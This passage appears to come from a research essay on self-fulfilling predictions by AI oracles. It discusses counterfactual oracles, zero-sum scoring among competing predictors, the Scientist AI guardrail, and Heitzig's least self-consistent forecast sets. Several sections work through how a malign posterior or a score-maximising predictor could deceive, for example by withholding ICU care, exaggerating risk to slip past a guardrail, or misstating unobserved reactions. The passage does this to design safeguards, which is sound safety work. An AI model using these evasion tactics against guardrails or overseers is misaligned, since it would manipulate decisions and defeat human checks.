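The guarantee also requires that nobody get the same information another way. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best forecast will account for people reading the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking again after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes think people probably would ask again, perhaps in different words, because they want an answer to every question.

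A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too. The reply was that this would make the imagined world very strange. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, ten erasures in a row have a probability of 10^(−20), and the person asking would probably be very frustrated by then. The oracle would be forecasting what that frustrated person would do.

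Separate oracles can also bring back the ties. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices would be if nobody read its own forecast but people read the other's. If one forecast is not a fixed point, the other oracle will give a different one, so the two can settle only on a fixed point.

In the startup example, suppose investors who can't see one oracle's forecast react to the other's. If the two forecasts are p₁ and p₂, the first oracle should announce g(p₂) and the second should announce g(p₁). Because Heitzig's g always increases, these conditions can both hold only if the forecasts are equal, and they must then be 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. The two oracles therefore have the same three possible answers as in the original problem, although each had only one correct answer in isolation.

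Asking the oracle to imagine that it doesn't exist leads to a similar result, because people in that world would want to build another oracle. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracle would have to imagine a world where oracles can't exist. They don't know how to train an oracle to do this, and forecasts about such a different world would often be useless. A commenter suggested a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, which would be closer to our own.

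They also suggest imagining that a much simpler oracle, which announces fixed probabilities, replaces the real one. This always gives a unique forecast, but which forecast it gives depends on the probabilities the designers choose. For the startup, a replacement that always announces 0.5 leads to a forecast of 0.42, while one that always announces 0.9 leads to 0.9.

### What an erasure does to simulators

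If the simulators' hypothesis dominates the posterior, the counterfactual oracle reports what that hypothesis predicts for the erased case, and people act on the report as they would on any other forecast. One advantage of erasures is that simulators can no longer increase their hypothesis's weight by making their own predictions come true, because a forecast that nobody reads can't fulfil itself.

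The simulators also lose weight more slowly if the oracle learns only from erasures. In the earlier example, each failed lie reduced their 10-bit lead by about 6.6 bits. If 1% of forecasts are erased, the average loss per lie falls to about 0.066 bits, so the simulators could tell about 150 lies before losing their lead. With more frequent erasures, they would lose it sooner, but people would get fewer answers.

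Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. The oracle still has a choice, and they warn that the worst questions are those in which naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. The short list does limit what simulators can send, but this limit is hard to keep if people combine answers. Two oracles that supply five bits each can together select one of 1,024 messages, and two answers that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination.

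### A forecast for every response

A forecast usually affects an outcome by changing what somebody does. People can therefore ask for a separate forecast for each thing they might do before deciding. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains why this creates a new problem and how competition between predictors can solve it.

One of Hudson's examples is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no forecast matches the risk that results from announcing it. A predictor that maximizes its score will announce exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the extra care, and these patients will go without it.

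Honest forecasts would put the risk at 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and the staff would provide the care. But the predictor can get a better score by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The staff then withhold it, so nobody finds out that the claim was false. The predictor's expected log loss is 0.47 bits, compared with 0.72 for honest forecasts, because the deaths of untreated patients are easier to predict. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable with one predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. A rule that favoured good outcomes could avoid it, but someone would have to specify which outcomes are good.

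Hudson's remedy uses at least two predictors and rewards each with its accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. A predictor gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because that raises the others' scores by the same amount. For each action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast.

Suppose both hospital predictors claim a 95% risk of death with extra care. If one switches to the honest 20%, the staff provide the care and the outcome tests both claims. The honest predictor loses 0.72 bits on average and its rival about 3.5, so it gains by being honest. Hudson proves that universal honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action. Under the theorem's conditions, no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so designers can't expect ordinary training to produce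 such incentives by accident.

Hudson also trained neural networks in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded them for influencing the decision. With ordinary scoring, the networks became better at predicting the outcome of whichever action was taken, but their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it, and did so fastest when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network.

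### What the conditions leave out

Conditional forecasts remove the choice among fixed points only if the conditions describe people's reactions completely. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecast can still influence what the diner orders. More detailed conditions help, and Hudson shows that people can search a huge list of actions by repeatedly halving it, which would take about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

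The startup case is harder because no single person decides how the startup responds. Investors choose how much to put in and employees choose how hard to work, and each may be guessing what the others will do. An oracle could truthfully report a high chance of success if everyone commits and a low chance if nobody does. The group would still have to settle on one of those results, so the choice is left to the people involved. That may be a good outcome even though the tie remains.

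A condition can also carry information that people didn't intend. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictive model works backwards from the condition it is given. If the condition is that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model infers that the treasure is there today. Similarly, if the condition is that investors will fund the startup, the model may infer that they have seen good evidence about the product. Its forecast would then overstate the effect of the funding itself.

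Competition also gives little protection against a malign posterior. Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Two copies of one universal predictor would agree with each other, and zero-sum scoring would encourage both to report the simulators' forecast. A rival with an independently designed prior could help. If the simulators made a good action look disastrous, an honest rival could recommend it and score higher when it succeeded. But if the simulators dominate both posteriors, neither predictor will expect to gain by correcting the other.

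### Giving the choice to audited code

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design that separates forecasting from deciding what to announce. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish established facts from claims that somebody made. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, then selects which forecasts to release.

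The Predictor treats an announcement as an intervention, an event that somebody brings about from outside. It can answer questions of the form "how likely is success if we announce 0.8?" for any number. Each has one answer, however many self-consistent forecasts there are, because the number comes with the question. To find a forecast it can release, the scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

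q = the Predictor's probability of the event, given that the scaffold announces q.

This is the fixed-point equation g(p) = p again. If it has several solutions, the scaffold selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If it has no solution, the scaffold can release a number that nearly satisfies the equation.

A guardrail also compares announcing each forecast with announcing nothing. The designers name a harmful event, and the scaffold withholds any forecast that would raise its odds too much. Suppose they name the failure of the founder's startup. Without a forecast, the chance of failure is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Announcing 0.1 raises the odds sixfold, to 9 to 1, while announcing 0.9 lowers them to 1 to 9. A strict enough guardrail would block the first forecast and allow the second. If the designers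 had instead named a competitor's bankruptcy, the guardrail might block the second and allow the first.

Scientist AI therefore keeps the choice and makes it visible, which is an improvement over a tie-breaker hidden in a network's random starting weights or in the details of a programming language. People must still say which outcomes they want to avoid, and the predicted risks come from the Predictor.

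### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training might still produce a Predictor that misjudges risks in a way that lets harm through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harmful event, compared with never answering, by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

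To define the two factors, they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the exact posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous fraction of any band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

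The proof is short. Within each band, training can raise the dangerous fraction to at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands can't exceed that limit either. Showing that both factors are small is harder.

For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence-invariant training, in which nothing may reward, rank or select a Predictor because of what its announcements cause. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something else that training rewards. They don't rule this out, and they separately assume a limit on it.

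The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

Their theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. That assumption would be unsafe, because a single cause, such as a hidden goal, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a million had that goal, the dangerous fraction would be about one in a million, however many mistakes the harm required. Christiano worried that an agent might be among the simplest things that predict well. If so, agents could be much more common in the bands with very low loss than in the others. Randomly initialized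 networks almost never fall in those bands, so nobody can measure the dangerous fraction there by sampling such networks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly. Tests could show that a proposed value is too low, but they can't certify it.

### If the exact posterior is malign

The theorem measures errors relative to the exact posterior. The malign-prior argument is about the posterior itself, so a Predictor that copied a malign posterior perfectly would have zero loss and no errors.

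Bengio and colleagues discuss a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor. They first reply that causing harm would still require a structured pattern of deviations, which is rare within each band. This doesn't answer the worry, because they count deviations from the exact posterior, and when simulators dominate that posterior, the simulators' forecasts don't deviate from it.

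Their second reply, that a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being one, is better. If the posterior gives a high probability to that agent causing harm, the guardrail will withhold the forecast. This works for a saboteur who is part of the world being forecast. But simulators also decide what their hypothesis predicts about harm, so just before an intervention they could predict that releasing the forecast is safe.

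The guardrail can sometimes catch them anyway, because it compares the odds of harm with the forecast released and withheld, and even a small weight on the honest hypothesis can raise very low odds a lot. For example, the honest hypothesis might assign harm a probability of 1 if the scaffold releases the forecast and 1 in 10,000 if it withholds it, while the simulators' hypothesis assigns the same probability in both cases.

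| Simulators' lead | Probability of harm they predict | Rise in the odds of harm if released |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 10,000 | About 11-fold |
| 20 bits | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |
| 10 bits | 1 in 10 | About 1% |

With a 10-bit lead, simulators who predict almost no harm would probably trigger the guardrail. They could avoid this by predicting a 10% risk whether or not the scaffold releases the forecast, which would hide the honest hypothesis's warning. If no harm then occurred, the exaggeration would lower their log score by only about 0.15 bits. With a 20-bit lead, they wouldn't need to exaggerate.

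Bengio and colleagues also expect that people could detect a dominant malicious explanation by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. This is an advantage over a predictor that only outputs the next bit. But the hypotheses in their framework are programs that supply a causal rule for every statement. That definition doesn't seem to rule out a program whose simulated inhabitants choose the rules, including the one that determines whether "simulators produced these data" is true. So engineers might have to examine the programs themselves instead of relying on what the programs predict about their own origins.

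Another requirement is that every future event follow the same causal mechanism as some past event. This makes a treacherous turn harder to express, because a hypothesis can't introduce new laws on the day of the intervention. However, "copy the data unless the decision is important" is a single mechanism that can operate from the beginning.

### Which assumptions exclude the problem

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument also requires the exact posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail. They treat this as an assumption about the whole system, partly because many releases that are safe individually could together cause harm. But the condition measures risk using the exact posterior's own probabilities, so a malign posterior that assigned a low probability to harm from its forecasts could satisfy it even if the real risk was high.

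They also exclude priors or data that someone has engineered to steer the posterior towards harm. Taken literally, this doesn't exclude simulators, who can't change the prior but exploit one that its designers chose in good faith because it favoured simple explanations. Bengio and colleagues give such a prior, one that favours short descriptions, as an example of neutrality.

Bengio and colleagues expect mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan to make up only a small part of such a prior, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. Christiano and Xu would reply that a very short program can produce a civilization that coordinates itself. Cohen's estimates give some reason to side with Bengio and colleagues, but the estimates are very uncertain.

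The proof therefore assumes that most of the malign-prior problem doesn't arise. It addresses the danger that training might stray from a good posterior, but barely addresses the danger that the posterior itself is bad. The explanations and the guardrail might expose a malign posterior in some cases, but the theorem doesn't depend on this.

### Reporting every forecast that could follow

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. The founder would receive a range of chances of success instead of a single number, 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. Since announcing a set also affects the outcome, the rule needs a reaction function that covers sets as well as single numbers. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. If C contains a single number p, f(C) equals g(p). If C is empty, the oracle has given no answer,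 and f(C) is the baseline of 0.40.

Requiring only that f(C) be in C is too weak. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement but gives the founder no information. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} also meet it, and neither contains the other, so there is no smallest set to report and the oracle would have to choose.

Heitzig's rule also considers what happens if people narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "between 0.1 and 0.4" might decide to believe 0.2 and act on it. The set should contain the result of every such narrowing and nothing else. Formally, let

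F(C) = the set of all values f(C′), where C′ is any subset of C.

A set is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, and the oracle reports the smallest set with this property.

Such a set always exists. Enlarging C gives it more subsets, so F(C) can only grow or stay the same. By a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, any such operation has a least fixed point, one contained in all the others. Unlike the 1954 proofs about public forecasts, this argument doesn't need a continuous reaction function. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the least set always contains the empty set's result, the baseline, and is never empty. If the forecast has no influence, the least set contains only the ordinary correct probability.

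The oracle can build the set step by step, starting from the empty set, which gives the baseline of 0.40. Announcing 0.40 would lead to 0.31, so it adds 0.31. Announcing 0.31 alone would lead to 0.23, and announcing both numbers together would lead to 0.27, so it adds those too. Repeating this indefinitely approaches the full set. Heitzig also includes the limit points, which are the values that sequences in the set approach.

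The number of subsets can grow from 4 to 16 to 65,536 in successive rounds, so Heitzig also gives approximate versions that finish in a limited number of steps. These round the answer outwards, so the result is never more precise than the exact set.

### What the founder would hear

Heitzig's example assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint m and the width w of the announced range, and that uncertainty pulls the result towards the baseline:

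f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The least set then covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the baseline is below the threshold at 0.8.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which must include the baseline and all the self-consistent single forecasts. It gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. Both rules leave the oracle nothing to choose, and both treat questions about success and failure the same way. But someone has to choose between the rules, and that choice affects the founder.

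| What the oracle announces | Founder's chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| The single number 0.40 | 0.31 |
| The least set | 0.22 |
| The even-handed set | 0.41 |

Heitzig reports the last figure, and the one for the least set follows from the same formula. The least set nearly halves the founder's chance compared with silence, so removing the oracle's discretion doesn't make its answer harmless. The even-handed set has almost no effect, but "somewhere between 10% and 90%" is of little use to an investor.

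The least set also depends heavily on the baseline. This is easiest to see when the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, and announcing a range never produces a result that announcing one of its individual values couldn't. Heitzig proves that if g is also continuous and never decreases, the least set runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach from there. A baseline of 0.79 gives a range of 0.10 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.90. A small error in the baseline can therefore turn a discouraging answer into a very encouraging one.

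Heitzig suggests the least set as a tie-breaking rule for Scientist AI's scaffold, where it would replace human judgement about which criteria to use. The rule doesn't fit exactly, because that scaffold announces one number rather than a set. Heitzig also suggests sets for handling uncertainty about the prior. For instance, an oracle could make the same forecast with several universal computers and report the full range. This would reveal a tie that depended on two bits of program length, but it would not help if simulators dominated the posterior on all of those computers.

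The construction takes the reaction function f as given, but a malign posterior could supply a false one. Suppose simulators claim that the startup will certainly succeed if the oracle stays silent, while the honest hypotheses put the chance at 0.40. With just over 67% of the weight, the simulators would raise the estimated baseline above 0.8, and the rule, working as intended but on false information, would move the reported range to the upper fixed point.

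Designers could check the baseline by occasionally keeping the oracle silent and recording what happens, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke use erasures. The rest of f is harder to check. Heitzig lists estimating it as an open problem, because designers can observe outcomes only for the reports the oracle actually makes. Simulators could therefore misstate the reaction to any set the oracle never announces, without any evidence to contradict them.
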